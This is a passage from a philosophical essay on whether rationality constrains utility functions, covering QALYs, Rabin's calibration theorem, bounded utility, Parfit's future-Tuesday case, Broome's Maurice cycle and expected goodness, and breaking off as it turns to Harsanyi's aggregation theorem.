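Each condition alone leaves one number open. Imposing both on positive amounts of money leaves only the straight line, the only function in both families. So two conditions that don't refer to any goal can determine a utility function completely. But a person who accepted both conditions would have to be risk-neutral about money at every scale, and would stake everything they own on a coin toss that paid slightly more than double. Most people would take this as a reason to reject at least one of the conditions.

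### Quality-adjusted life years

Formal conditions of this kind have had most practical influence in medicine, where outcomes differ in both length and quality of life. A quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, is a year of life multiplied by a weight for health, with 1 for full health and 0 for being dead. Ten years with a disability whose weight is 0.8 come to 8 QALYs. As a utility function for someone whose health stays the same until death, this is

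U(Q,T) = V(Q)·T,

where T is the number of years lived and V(Q) is the weight of health state Q.

In *Utility Functions for Life Years and Health Status* (1980), Pliskin, Shepard and Weinstein looked for a utility function to guide treatment of coronary artery disease and chronic kidney disease, where patients may have to choose between a longer life and better health. Given the VNM axioms, three conditions produce the QALY formula.

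- *Mutual utility independence.* Preferences between gambles on health don't depend on how long the person will live, and preferences between gambles on length of life don't depend on the person's health.
- *Constant proportional tradeoff.* Someone who would give up five of their last ten years for full health would also give up fifteen of their last thirty.
- *Risk neutrality for life years.* In any given state of health, ten years for certain are exactly as good as a coin toss between twenty years and immediate death.

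The first two conditions lead back to the proportional case. Suppose T years with an illness are as good as qT years in full health, for every T. Then any gamble on years with the illness is as good as the same gamble in full health with every duration multiplied by q. By utility independence, the person ranks gambles on years the same way in both states, so multiplying every duration by q doesn't change the person's preferences between these gambles. If there are enough health states with different values of q, utility must be a power or a logarithm of time. The logarithm and the negative powers are ruled out because they have no finite value at zero years. This leaves (V(Q)·T)^r, where r reflects the person's attitude to risk. Risk neutrality sets r to 1.

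The value of r affects how researchers should measure the weights. In a "time tradeoff", people say how many healthy years would be as good as ten years with the illness, and an answer of five gives a weight of 0.5. In a "standard gamble", they say what chance of a cure would just make them willing to risk death, as with the patient whose disability had a utility of 0.8. If r is 1, the two methods should give the same weight, but if r is 0.7, someone whose time tradeoff weight is 0.5 will have a gamble weight of 0.5^0.7, or about 0.62.

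Bleichrodt, Wakker and Johannesson (1997), in *Characterizing QALYs by Risk Neutrality*, showed that most of these conditions are unnecessary. They assumed only risk neutrality for life years in every health state and a "zero-condition", which says that all health states are equally good if they last zero years. Risk neutrality makes utility a straight line in life years T for each health state Q, so U(Q,T) = C(Q) + V(Q)·T. The zero-condition makes all these lines start at the same point, so C(Q) is the same number for every state. Subtracting that number leaves V(Q)·T and doesn't change any preference.

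Because risk neutrality and the zero-condition together imply constant proportional tradeoffs, anyone who objects to such tradeoffs has to reject at least one of the two conditions. Bleichrodt and colleagues call the zero-condition self-evident in medicine. Of the conditions considered here, it comes closest to a requirement of rationality, since zero years in pain and zero years in comfort are the same outcome described in two ways. Risk neutrality is harder to defend as a requirement of rationality. A parent with ten years left may refuse to risk them for a chance of twenty because they want to see a child grow up, and that refusal doesn't seem to be a mistake.

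### How closely people's choices fit the QALY conditions

Bleichrodt and colleagues report that people's choices generally violate risk neutrality. More recently, *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)* (Turner, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that studies of gambles on survival also consistently find departures from risk neutrality, and that these departures may partly explain why standard gambles and time tradeoffs keep giving different weights.

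If risk neutrality fails, the more general formula with r might still fit. In *The Validity of QALYs*, Bleichrodt and Johannesson tested this by asking 172 students in Stockholm and Rotterdam to value two health states resembling back pain and rheumatism, using time tradeoffs over ten and thirty years and standard gambles. Only 39 students satisfied constant proportional tradeoff exactly, 23 satisfied utility independence of health from length of life, and 10 satisfied both.

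The students had never had to trade years of life before, so the researchers let them mark a range of answers when they found it hard to choose one. Allowing for these ranges, at most 155 students satisfied constant proportional tradeoff, 130 satisfied utility independence and 118 satisfied both. The true numbers may be lower, because a wide enough range is compatible with almost any condition. On average, the students' answers fit constant proportional tradeoff reasonably well, but their answers at different durations contradicted utility independence. Bleichrodt and Johannesson describe some earlier studies in which people would give up no time for better health when they had only a short time left. In their systematic review, *The QALY model and individual preferences for health states and health profiles* (2005), Tsuchiya and Dolan also concluded that how long a health state lasts affects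 people's preferences.

Part of the misfit comes from people giving less weight to later years. In *Valuation of the EQ-5D-Y-5L Using DCE Methods*, Yu, Roudijk and colleagues (2026) asked 955 Australian adults to choose between lives of different lengths and qualities. They estimated that these adults discounted future years at 17% a year, while another 947 adults, who imagined a ten-year-old child instead of themselves, discounted future years at 15%.

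Bleichrodt and colleagues had suggested repairing this by letting T stand for discounted years. The proof then works as before, and a person who is risk-neutral about discounted years is risk-averse about calendar years. The formula that Yu and colleagues used for discounted time is a constant multiplied by 1 − e^(−kT), so the repair replaces the straight line with the exponential function from the first condition above. At a discount rate of 17%, the first ten years of life are worth more than five times as much as the next ten. If the same function governed gambles, people would be indifferent between just under four years for certain and a coin toss between twenty years and immediate death. The Australian survey did not include gambles, so it can't confirm that prediction.

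Surveys raise a problem even for the zero-condition. Pullenayegum, Jonker and colleagues (2025), in *Immediate Death*, analysed the choices of 970 people in Trinidad and Tobago, who discounted future years at 23%. On a scale where full health is 1 and a life of zero length is 0, immediate death had a value of −0.28 (−2.1 if the analysis ignored discounting). The proof also requires utility to follow the same line all the way down to zero years, and these answers imply a jump just before that point. They do not refute the zero-condition itself, because nobody compared one zero-length life with another. People may differ in what they take "immediate death" to mean, which could explain the jump.

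QALYs can still be useful. As Turner and colleagues note, economists who use them to evaluate treatments typically aim to maximise health itself rather than the satisfaction of patients' preferences. But this defence depends on a view about what health services are for, which cannot be derived from formal conditions on preferences.

### Rabin's calibration theorem

Risk neutrality looks too strong for years of life and large sums of money. But Rabin's 2000 theorem shows that it is surprisingly hard to avoid for small sums.

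Many people would refuse a coin toss between losing $10 and gaining $11. Suppose someone would refuse it however rich or poor they were, is never risk-seeking, and maximises expected utility over total wealth. Rabin showed that this person must then refuse every 50-50 bet in which they could lose $100, even if they could win a billion dollars. *Rabin's calibration theorem revisited* (Balter, Chau and Schweizer, 2022) simplifies the proof and lowers the loss from $100 to $88.

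The proof only compares successive $11 steps in wealth. Refusing the small bet means the next $11 adds no more utility than the last $10 did. Because the person is never risk-seeking, each dollar adds at most as much utility as the one before it, so the last $10 added at most 10/11 as much as the last $11. Each $11 step therefore adds at most 10/11 as much utility as the step below it.

Let the next step up be worth one unit. All the steps above the person's present wealth are then worth at most 1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + … = 11 units in total. Going down, the first step is worth at least 1.1 units, the second at least 1.21, and so on, so the first eight steps, which cover $88, are worth at least about 12.6 units in total. The loss of $88 therefore outweighs any possible gain.

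Balter and colleagues also calculated which other bets a person would refuse if they refused bets with a $100 loss at every level of wealth. Each entry in the table is a gain that the person would still turn down in an even bet with the loss at the left of its row.

| Loss in the larger bet | Refuses lose $100 / gain $101 | Refuses lose $100 / gain $105 | Refuses lose $100 / gain $110 |
|---|---|---|---|
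| $400 | $415 | $483 | $601 |
| $800 | $866 | $1,280 | $6,716 |
| $1,000 | $1,107 | $1,918 | any gain |
| $2,000 | $2,491 | any gain | any gain |
| $8,000 | any gain | any gain | any gain |

The extreme results follow even if we don't know whether a person would refuse small bets when very rich. Suppose we know only that they refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 whenever their wealth is below $300,000. Then at a wealth of $290,000, they must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining more than $2.4 million.

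The theorem is even more damaging for anyone who accepts the condition about adding the same sum to every prize. They don't need to assume separately that the person would refuse at every level of wealth, because under that condition a single refusal implies all the others. Balter and colleagues point out that the function they derive in their proof is practically the exponential one.

The small refusals are consistent, because an exponential utility function satisfies all four axioms and produces all of them, along with the absurd refusals of large bets. The theorem helps people find out what their preferences imply, as Savage thought axioms should. Most people who see the table will find that they don't want to refuse the larger bets. To keep maximising expected utility over total wealth, they will have to take small bets at nearly even odds, at least at some levels of wealth.

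They might give up expected utility instead. Under Buchak's rule with r(p) = p² and utility proportional to money, a person accepts a 50–50 bet only if the gain is more than three times the loss. That person turns down a bet to lose $10 or gain $11 but accepts one to lose $100 or gain $1,000. Giving up expected utility does not avoid the problem in general, however. *Calibration Results for Non-Expected Utility Theories* (Safra and Segal, 2008) shows that similar arguments apply to many rival theories.

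Another reply, from the economists James Cox and Vjollca Sadiraj, is that the problem arises only if utility depends on total wealth rather than income, as Schechter (2006) explains in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*. If the outcomes are gains and losses, refusing the small bet at every level of wealth is a single preference repeated many times, so little follows about larger bets. But this treats having $990 after losing $10 as a different outcome from having $990 after winning $10, and defenders of the reply have to explain why a rational person may care about that difference.

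### Why infinite lotteries count against unbounded functions

Hansson's exponential function has an upper limit, which is why no sum of money, however large, could tempt his cautious chooser. In the QALY formula, each further healthy year adds as much utility as the last, so utility can grow without limit. Some philosophers think that rationality requires utility to have both an upper and a lower limit, and their argument starts from the St Petersburg lottery.

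Nicolas Bernoulli's original version of this coin-tossing gamble, in a letter of 1713, paid $2ⁿ if the first heads came on toss n. The expected payout is infinite, yet hardly anyone would give their house for a ticket. If utility is the logarithm of the prize, the ticket is worth only as much as $4 for certain. But this solution fails if the prizes are large enough. If a utility function has no upper limit, then for every n some outcome xₙ has a utility of at least 2ⁿ, and a lottery that yields each xₙ with probability 1/2ⁿ has infinite expected utility.

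Unbounded functions satisfy all four axioms as long as lotteries have finitely many outcomes. The conflict appears if we extend the axioms to infinite lotteries and also assume that improving some of a lottery's prizes never makes it worse. Let S be the lottery described above, and let S_N be a version that pays the lowest prize if heads has not come up by toss N. S is at least as good as S_N, and the expected utility of S_N is at least N. Since N can be as large as we like, S is better than every outcome.

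Continuity then fails, as it did when the prizes were in units of utility. A gamble that gives S with any probability q > 0, and an ordinary outcome C otherwise, is worth at least qN + (1−q)u(C) for every N, so it is better than every ordinary outcome. The same argument with worse and worse prizes rules out utility functions with no lower limit.

Unbounded utility still causes trouble if its defenders give up continuity on the grounds that it was never meant for such cases. Suppose someone holds a ticket for S. Every possible prize is finite, so whatever they win, they will prefer a fresh ticket, even one with a unit of utility taken off each prize. They can foresee that learning the result will lead them to trade their prize for a ticket worse than the original, so they would pay not to be told what they had won. Jeffrey Sanford Russell and Yoaav Isaacs, in *Infinite Prospects* (2021), trace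 such behaviour to a failure of independence when it is extended to mixtures of infinitely many lotteries.

Expected utility also stops being a usable guide to choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the "Petrograd" game, which pays a dollar more than the St Petersburg game on every possible sequence of tosses. It is obviously better, but both games have the same infinite expectation. In the "Pasadena" game, the prizes alternate between gains and losses, and the terms of the expected value are 1 − ½ + ⅓ − ¼ and so on. Adding these terms in a different order can produce any total, so the game has no expected value, even though the coin and the prizes are fully specified.

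The philosopher Mark Colyvan proposed comparing two games toss by toss and averaging the differences, which correctly puts Petrograd one unit ahead. This method requires the same coin to settle both games, so that each result has a definite difference to average. Other philosophers would ignore very small probabilities. But in a lottery with a billion equally likely prizes, every probability is tiny, so this rule needs some way of grouping the prizes first. The philosopher Vann McGee argued in 1999 that the utility function should be bounded, which removes all of these problems.

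### The case against bounds

A bound also has drawbacks when no lottery is infinite. Suppose that T healthy years have a utility of 1 − 2^(−T/50), so that every additional 50 years halves the distance to the upper bound of 1. Someone certain to live 500 healthy years then has a utility of about 0.99902. They would refuse a drug that had a one in a thousand chance of killing them immediately and would otherwise extend their life to a million years, because its expected utility is less than 0.999 however long the extension.

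If their utility function is linear in years, the same person takes the drug. But they also give up 500 certain years for a gamble with a one in a million chance of 501 million years and immediate death otherwise, because the gamble's expected value is 501 years.

In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas argue that there is no comfortable position between these two. Suppose a person has 500 healthy years for certain and is offered a series of swaps, each of which cuts the chance of winning by 1% of its current value and makes the prize enormously longer. Each swap looks like a bargain, but after a thousand of them the chance of surviving at all is about one in 23,000. If every swap is an improvement, then by transitivity the final gamble is better than 500 certain years. Beckstead and Thomas call a theory that accepts this conclusion "reckless",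 and one that turns down a swap, however great the gain and however small the added risk, "timid". The remaining option is to reject transitivity.

This is a real drawback for both sides, and the VNM axioms don't determine which side should accept it. With the ceiling given above, the person refuses the first swap. If the function approached its ceiling more slowly, the person would accept more swaps but would still refuse one eventually. Which one they refused would depend on how quickly the function levelled off.

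Another objection to bounds follows from the results at the start of this section. If amounts can be any positive or negative number, every function that satisfies the condition about adding the same sum is unbounded in at least one direction. For example, −e^(−kx) has a ceiling but no floor. Someone whose utility is bounded both above and below must therefore change some of their preferences when the same amount is added to every outcome. For a bettor, this only means that wealth affects caution, which is unobjectionable. But if the amounts are the total happiness of everyone who ever lives, whether to take a risk to help people today could depend on how many happy people lived in ancient Egypt, even though no choice made now can affect them.

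A defender of bounds can reply that this dependence is odd but not inconsistent, whereas a person with an unbounded function would pay to avoid learning what they had won. Of the conditions considered here, boundedness therefore has the best claim to be a requirement of rationality, because the argument for it extends the axioms instead of describing an attitude to risk. But someone who thinks the axioms apply only to finite lotteries can reject that extension and keep an unbounded function without contradiction. Accepting a bound also wouldn't help the patient with a disability choose a utility for disabled life. With death at 0 and full health at 1, every utility between them is already bounded, so the condition rules none of them out.

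## Third view: some preferences are irrational even when consistent

Someone can satisfy the four axioms and have a bounded utility function but still want things that seem mad, like the patient who ranks death above full health. Some philosophers conclude that rationality limits what people may prefer, as well as how their preferences fit together.

### Future Tuesdays and a saucer of mud

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit described a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he ignores any that fall on a Tuesday. He would choose an agonising operation on Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he will be the one who suffers, and that Tuesday is only a name in a calendar. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone would.

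This man's preferences are easy to represent with a utility function, in which the utility of each outcome is minus the pain it contains on future days other than Tuesday. If the Tuesday operation involves 90 units of pain and the Wednesday one 20, their utilities are 0 and −20. He will also prefer having the Tuesday operation for sure to a 1% chance of the Wednesday one, which has an expected utility of −0.2. He has no false beliefs, and he chooses effective means to his ends, so Hume could not fault him either. Parfit still thought he was irrational, because the fact that a pain falls on a Tuesday is no reason to mind it less.

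Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) has a case that people often compare with Parfit's. A man says he wants a saucer of mud, but doesn't want it for anything. Anscombe thought we would then look for some way the mud seemed desirable to him. Perhaps it is a symbol, or he enjoys it, or he wants something to call his own. If he rejects every suggestion, we no longer understand what he means by "want". Her claim is about which desires are intelligible, and it restricts utility functions very little, because almost any answer about what is good about the mud, even a foolish one, would make the desire intelligible.

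The philosopher Sharon Street defended the Tuesday man in a 2009 article. She argued that we think he is irrational because we know so little about him. Any real person who talked like this would almost certainly be confused or in conflict with himself, and we may be reacting to that. In her view, once we fully imagine a person whose indifference is stable and fits the rest of his outlook, he seems very alien, but he isn't making a mistake.

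The preferences of the man Parfit describes change over time. On Monday he would pay to exchange the mild operation on Wednesday for the agonising one on Tuesday, and on Tuesday morning he would pay a lot more to change back. A Humean who requires consistency over time can criticise that without taking a view on whether pain on Tuesdays matters. If pain didn't bother him on Tuesdays even while he had it, the conflict would disappear, but it would be much less obvious that he is wrong to ignore it in advance. The hardest case for Street is a man who minds the pain terribly, sticks to his plan anyway and never regrets it. Many people will still think that he is making a mistake. Street would disagree, and neither side seems able to argue against the other without relying on an intuition about whether pain matters.

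### Maurice's cycle

In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), John Broome objects to the Humean view by arguing that there is no stable moderate version of it. His objection does not depend on intuitions about strange desires. Extreme Humeans think that any preferences are rational, while moderate Humeans think that some combinations of preferences are irrational. Savage and most decision theorists are moderates. They accept consistency requirements such as transitivity, and also a link between ends and means. If you prefer the result of one act to the result of another, and don't care about the acts themselves, it is irrational to prefer the second act.

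His example is Maurice, who finds sightseeing boring and so would rather stay at home than visit Rome. Mountaineering frightens him, so he would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering. But if the choice is between mountaineering and staying at home, he goes mountaineering, because he thinks staying at home would be cowardly. He doesn't think it is cowardly to choose Rome over mountaineering, since visiting Rome is a cultured thing to do.

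Maurice prefers home to Rome, Rome to mountaineering and mountaineering to home. No utility function on those three outcomes fits his preferences, yet he sounds fairly sensible. The natural response is to count four outcomes, because staying at home after refusing to climb is different from staying at home after refusing a trip to Rome. He ranks home having turned down Rome first, then Rome, then mountaineering, then home having turned down mountaineering. This ranking has no cycle, and utilities of 3, 2, 1 and 0 represent it. Philosophers use the term "individuation of outcomes" for deciding which differences make two results count as different outcomes.

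Unfortunately, the same move removes every cycle. Anyone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can say that A with B turned down is a different outcome from A with C turned down. We can even split all three of Maurice's outcomes this way and write down a utility function without knowing anything about his reasons.

| Choice | Utility 1 | Utility 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Home or Rome | Home, having turned down Rome | Rome, having turned down home |
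| Rome or mountaineering | Rome, having turned down mountaineering | Mountaineering, having turned down Rome |
| Home or mountaineering | Mountaineering, having turned down home | Home, having turned down mountaineering |

Each of these six outcomes is available in only one of the choices. Transitivity applies when two preferences have an outcome in common, and here none do. We could have put a 1 beside whichever option Maurice chose in each row. So if people may split outcomes as they like, transitivity rules out no pattern of choices. The reply to Allais that adds regret to the description of a prize already suggested that independence has the same problem.

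### A requirement to be indifferent

Broome proposes to limit splitting by counting two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He calls such a difference a "justifier". The effect is the same if we let people split outcomes as finely as they like but require them to be indifferent between outcomes when there is no justifier. If nothing justifies a preference between the two ways of staying at home, Maurice has to be indifferent between the top and bottom of his four-place ranking. That is inconsistent with preferring the top to Rome, Rome to mountaineering and mountaineering to the bottom.

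If rationality requires indifference between certain options, transitivity can rule out some patterns of choice. But that requirement also makes particular preferences irrational, such as preferring one way of staying at home to the other, however well they fit with the person's other preferences. Humeans deny that any preference is irrational in this way. Broome concludes that they must either accept every pattern of choice, which makes their view extreme, or stop being Humeans.

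*Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) adds a case that makes the extreme option look bad. Herb is choosing between shares in Fiat, Renault and Volkswagen, and his only objective is a high return. He likes Fiat when the alternative is Renault, but hates Volkswagen when the alternative is Renault and hates Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen. He therefore prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat. If Maurice may split "home", Herb may split "Fiat", which makes his preferences transitive too. Most people would excuse Maurice and criticise Herb, even though their preferences have the same form.

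A moderate Humean might appeal to the link between ends and means. A Fiat share pays the same whichever share Herb turned down to get it, so if he cares only about returns, he has no basis for treating the two cases differently. This is a good objection, but Herb can escape it by saying that he also wants, for its own sake, not to own Fiat shares after turning down Volkswagen. The only criticism left is that this isn't worth wanting, and a Humean can't make that criticism.

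Broome can, because he ties justifiers to goodness. If staying at home after refusing to climb really is cowardly, it is a worse outcome than staying at home after refusing Rome, and Maurice's preferences are rational. Filipović replies that it soon becomes unclear what counts as a justifier. Suppose Maurice isn't worried about cowardice, but expects to watch a documentary about mountains at home and would feel silly doing that after refusing to climb one. If feeling silly is a justifier, it is hard to see why Herb's hatred isn't, since both are unpleasant feelings that arise only with a particular alternative. If feeling silly isn't a justifier, Maurice can ask why he should ignore something that matters to him. Broome seems to need a list of rationally permitted feelings, and Filipović doubts that anyone could write one without first deciding which preferences are rational.

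I think Broome's side has a better answer than a list. Both feelings could count, to the extent that they make the outcome worse for the person who has them. Herb's distaste would then make the outcome worse for him, but probably only slightly, and it would justify his choice only if it outweighed the money he lost. This relies on judgments about how good outcomes are, but Broome argued that we can't avoid them.

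Money pumps don't distinguish Maurice from Herb either. Suppose Maurice has a mountaineering trip booked. He pays a little to exchange it for Rome, and a little more to exchange Rome for staying at home. A dealer then offers him the mountains again. Refusing would be cowardly, so he pays a third time and is back where he started, even though his four-way ranking is transitive. Broome thinks this trick is unfair, because the dealer changes what Maurice has by making the new offer. He compares it to stealing a man's shirt and selling it back to him. Filipović objects that the dealer knows nothing Maurice doesn't, and that if obeying the axioms is supposed to protect people from exploitation, it ought to protect them from this. He concludes that money pumps only work when outcomes are things people can trade, such as tickets and shares. When outcomes are described that way, transitivity has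 many reasonable-looking counterexamples, including Maurice. He also cites a 2016 review by Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, which covered more than a hundred studies of people who violated the axioms and found no evidence that anyone had turned them into money pumps.

### Preferences that nobody could act on

The philosopher James Dreier tried in 1996 to show that transitivity still constrains preferences after staying home is split into separate outcomes. Maurice prefers staying home having turned down Rome to going to Rome, and going to Rome to mountaineering. By transitivity, he must also prefer staying home having turned down Rome to mountaineering. He can never make that choice, because if he stays home when mountaineering is available, mountaineering is what he has turned down. But Dreier thinks Maurice can still imagine the choice by asking himself whether he would stay home if doing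 so weren't cowardly. If he would, his preferences are transitive. If he would still go mountaineering, they are not, and cowardice doesn't explain the cycle.

Decision theorists were already relying on preferences of this kind, so they are not a device invented to save the theory. Savage's proof assumes that people can rank every possible assignment of outcomes to states of the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone choosing between lemonade and cocoa for the weekend. Lemonade is better in hot weather, so the outcome has to be "I drink lemonade in hot weather". But then the person must also rank an option that produces this outcome when the weather is cold. Adding more detail to outcomes creates more of these nonsensical options.

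Wedgwood thinks that splitting outcomes by what else was available is fatal to the theorem, at least for people who treat utility as a summary of preferences. To find the utility of Rome, for example, we would ask Maurice to choose between Rome and a gamble on his best and worst outcomes. His worst outcome is staying at home having turned down mountaineering. That can't be a result of this gamble, because he isn't being offered mountaineering.

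Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory helps Dreier somewhat. In Jeffrey's theory, people rank propositions they believe possible, whether or not they can choose between them. Maurice could ask whether he would rather learn that he is going to stay at home after turning down Rome, or that he is going mountaineering. Both are possible, and he may well have a preference. However, the theory's axioms usually leave open more than one utility function, even after allowing for changes of scale.

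None of this helps with Herb because, as Filipović points out, he can easily pass Dreier's test. He likes Fiat when the alternative is Renault, so he probably prefers "Fiat, having turned down Renault" to Volkswagen. Anyone with circular choices can hold the imaginary preferences that Dreier asks for. Transitivity would then restrict only what people imagine, and they could still choose however they liked.

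### Descriptions that leave nothing out

In another defence of the moderate Humean, Mamou (2020) argues that the problem arises only if people redescribe their outcomes after someone has caught them in a cycle. On this account, decision theory applies only to a description that already includes everything the person cares about, so no outcome is left to split. A separate theory has to judge whether the description is a good one. If decision theory had to do that too, we couldn't tell whether a cycle was due to irrational preferences or to a bad description.

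This rules out one excuse for cyclic preferences. Someone who cares only about money can't defend a cycle by mentioning what they turned down, because by their own account it makes no difference to them. Transitivity also remains useful in the way Savage used it, because a person who notices a cycle has to decide whether they really care about the difference that would remove it. Many people will find that they don't, and will change a preference.

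But Herb does care which share he turned down, so the full description of his outcomes includes it, and he counts as rational again. Filipović thinks this will happen with any test based on what the person finds relevant, because the same interests decide both what counts as a separate outcome and how the person ranks it. If someone puts A in two different places in a ranking, they usually have a reason, and that reason is enough to make A two outcomes. Forbidding differences that consist only in what was turned down would not help either. Herb could say that Italian shares will do worse than German ones because of Italy's subordination to Germany in the Second World War, and think of this only when comparing Fiat with Volkswagen.

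Mamou's defence therefore lets people use transitivity to criticise themselves, but it gives outsiders no grounds for criticising someone who insists that an odd distinction matters. Some Humeans may be happy with that, but it means accepting Broome's main point that no pattern of choices is irrational in itself unless some differences don't deserve to matter.

### Transitivity only in some domains

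Filipović himself would identify outcomes with things that people can choose, trade and keep regardless of the alternatives, so staying at home would be a single outcome. An outcome's history can still matter. For example, stolen $100 can differ from $100 received as a gift. But the options a person turned down can't make two outcomes different. On this view, Maurice's preferences are intransitive, and since he seems rational, Filipović concludes that rationality requires transitivity in some domains but not in others.

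Someone with intransitive preferences needs another way to choose. Filipović mentions "satisficing", Herbert Simon's idea of taking the first option that is good enough, and Gerd Gigerenzer's theory that a rule is rational if it performs better than other rules in a particular environment. If Maurice finds all three holidays acceptable, he can take the first one he is offered and avoid switching endlessly between them or losing money to a dealer.

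However, he may go mountaineering just because somebody suggested it first, when he would rather have gone to Rome. He no longer has a utility function on his three holidays, so there is no question of which function is correct for choices like his. The proposal also doesn't yet explain what is wrong with Herb, whose preferences depend on the alternatives too. Presumably, transitivity applies to investment because the point of investing is to make money. But if so, we have classified the domain by deciding which aims count in it, and Herb's dislike of certain pairs of shares doesn't count. Filipović admits that the proposal is only a sketch and that much of the work of matching rules to environments remains.

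### When the outcomes are whole histories

Rohin Shah, a researcher in AI safety, made a similar point about artificial agents. If an outcome is the entire history of the world, including everything the agent does, then any behaviour maximises some utility function. We can assign a utility of 1 to histories in which the agent does what it actually does and 0 to all others. This works even for a robot that twitches at random or a rock. It is the construction in Maurice's table on a larger scale, because no complete history is ever available in two different choices.

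The usual reply is that we should look for a simple utility function. Someone comparing twenty shares two at a time makes 190 choices. If they want the highest return, we can predict all 190 from that fact and a list of expected returns. A function that merely records their choices is as long as the list of choices and predicts nothing new. So learning that an agent maximises a simple utility function can be very informative, even though every agent maximises some function. But a utility function can be simple, and therefore a useful description, without the preferences it describes being rational. A patient who just wants to die as soon as possible has a simple but terrible utility function, while Maurice's more complicated preferences are quite reasonable.

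### Choosing by expected goodness

If only some differences between outcomes deserve to matter, an obvious suggestion is that they are the ones that make an outcome better or worse. Broome and Wedgwood both build on this idea. In *The Coherence of Good* (1991), a chapter of his book *Weighing Goods*, Broome argues that "better than" satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory, whether it means better for one person or better overall. He thinks it is a matter of logic that if A is better than B and B better than C, then A is better than C. Filipović isn't convinced that this has the same status as the law of non-contradiction, or that a truth of logic about goodness would explain why people's preferences should follow it.

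Wedgwood reaches a similar position by asking what preferences are. If they are likings, there is no reason to expect them to be consistent. Someone can look forward to learning from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* and also dread its hundreds of pages of earnest argument, without being irrational. If preferences are choices, they can depend on what else is available. The person torn between the army and the priesthood considers both worth choosing until someone offers the same army career with better pay. The original army career is then no longer worth choosing, but the priesthood still is, so the person now prefers the priesthood to it, which they did not before.

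That leaves the possibility that preferring A to B is judging that A is better. Wedgwood shows that this judgment can't simply be a belief that A is better. Suppose you are 51% confident that A is better than B by one unit, and 49% confident that B is better than A by a hundred units. You think A is probably better, but you should choose B, because its expected advantage is 0.49 × 100 − 0.51 × 1, or about 48 units. Your choice should be guided by each option's expected goodness, which is calculated like expected utility but with degrees of goodness in place of utilities.

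Preferences that follow expected goodness are automatically transitive and independent, for the same reason that preferences based on expected utility are. But Wedgwood points out that the person is then choosing by expected goodness, so describing the choice in terms of preference and utility adds nothing. He concludes that rational choices maximise expected goodness, given rational degrees of belief about what is good.

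On this view, the number that the patient with a disability chooses is an estimate of how good life with the disability is, and it can be too high or too low. Suppose that, on a scale of goodness with death at 0 and full health at 1, the patient is 60% confident that life with the disability is worth 0.9 and 40% confident that it is worth 0.6. Its expected goodness is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.78. The patient should refuse the first operation, at 0.75, and accept the gentler procedure, at 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.78 = 0.812. If the patient then meets people who have lived with the condition for years, and becomes 90% confident in the higher value, the expected goodness of living with it rises to 0.87. The gentler procedure rises only to 0.848, so the patient should now refuse that as well. A Humean can also let the patient learn what the disability is like, but would not treat the number as an estimate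 that could be wrong. A patient who ranks death above full health is almost certainly wrong, and so is Parfit's man, because agony is no less bad on a Tuesday than on any other day.

The claim that a gamble is exactly as good as the average goodness of its results goes further. In *Lessons from economics*, Broome calls this a hypothesis and points out that risk itself might be bad for a person. Wedgwood also accepts that people may rationally be cautious about any ordinary kind of goodness, so he says that rational choices maximise expected "choiceworthiness". This view could also be empty, because choiceworthiness can't explain why a choice is rational if we define it as whatever makes the formula hold.

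### Disagreement about goodness

The most common objection to this view is that people disagree about what is good. Two patients with the same evidence may still assign life with a disability values of 0.6 and 0.8, and no measurement could show who is closer. José Luis Bermúdez has a related worry. According to a review of his book *Decision Theory and Rationality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he grants that a theory based on betterness could assess choices a person has never faced. But he thinks it couldn't guide anyone's actions, because people can't use the betterness relation itself in their reasoning.

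Wedgwood replies to Bermúdez that people don't need direct access to goodness, any more than they need direct access to tomorrow's weather. In both cases they act on their degrees of belief. This allows a person to be uncertain about what is good, and learning that others disagree may be a reason to become less certain. But it includes no method for two people to reach the same degrees of belief about goodness, and they can't settle the question by waiting, as they can with the weather.

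People resist the idea of objective goodness partly because they fear that somebody will impose it. Broome (1999), in *Ethics out of Economics*, argues that this fear confuses what is better with what ought to be done. He imagines a valley where a flood is certain to ruin the farmers on one side of the river and leave those on the other side rich. Flood defences would keep everyone modestly prosperous. Suppose ruin has a value of 0, modest prosperity 0.7 and great wealth 1. If every farmer is an optimist and gives their own side an 80% chance of escaping, each expects 0.8 without the defences and 0.7 with them. So they all oppose the defences, although half of them are certain to be ruined. Broome thinks building the defences would be better, but he is inclined to say the government shouldn't build them, because everyone is against it.

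The farmers disagree about probabilities, but the point also applies to disagreements about value. A doctor can believe a patient is wrong about how good life with a disability would be and still think the patient should decide.

Disagreement is a bigger problem in some cases than in others. Hardly anyone disputes that agony is bad on every day of the week, and nobody seems likely to defend Herb's view of Fiat. On questions like these, the view that goodness determines the numbers can exclude preferences that the axioms allow. But careful people disagree about how bad it is to live with a particular disability, or whether the army is a better career than the church. If there is a correct number in these cases, we don't know it, and a patient who says 0.6 may be as rational as one who says 0.8.

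## Fourth view: impartial morality selects a utility function

Even if Ana and Ben are each entitled to their own view of life with a disability, a clinic that can cure only one of them has to choose. It needs a utility function on whole outcomes, such as Ana being cured while Ben stays disabled, and neither patient's preferences provide one. In two papers, from 1953 and 1955, the economist John Harsanyi argued that rationality and impartiality require this function to be a sum or an average of the utilities of everyone affected. Utilitarians such as John Stuart Mill had assumed that utilities should be added up, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, credit Harsanyi with the first compelling arguments for doing so.

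His theorems restrict the preferences of someone who chooses on behalf of other people. They take each person's utility function as given, so they don't help Ana decide whether disabled life is worth 0.8 or 0.6 to her.

### The aggregation theorem

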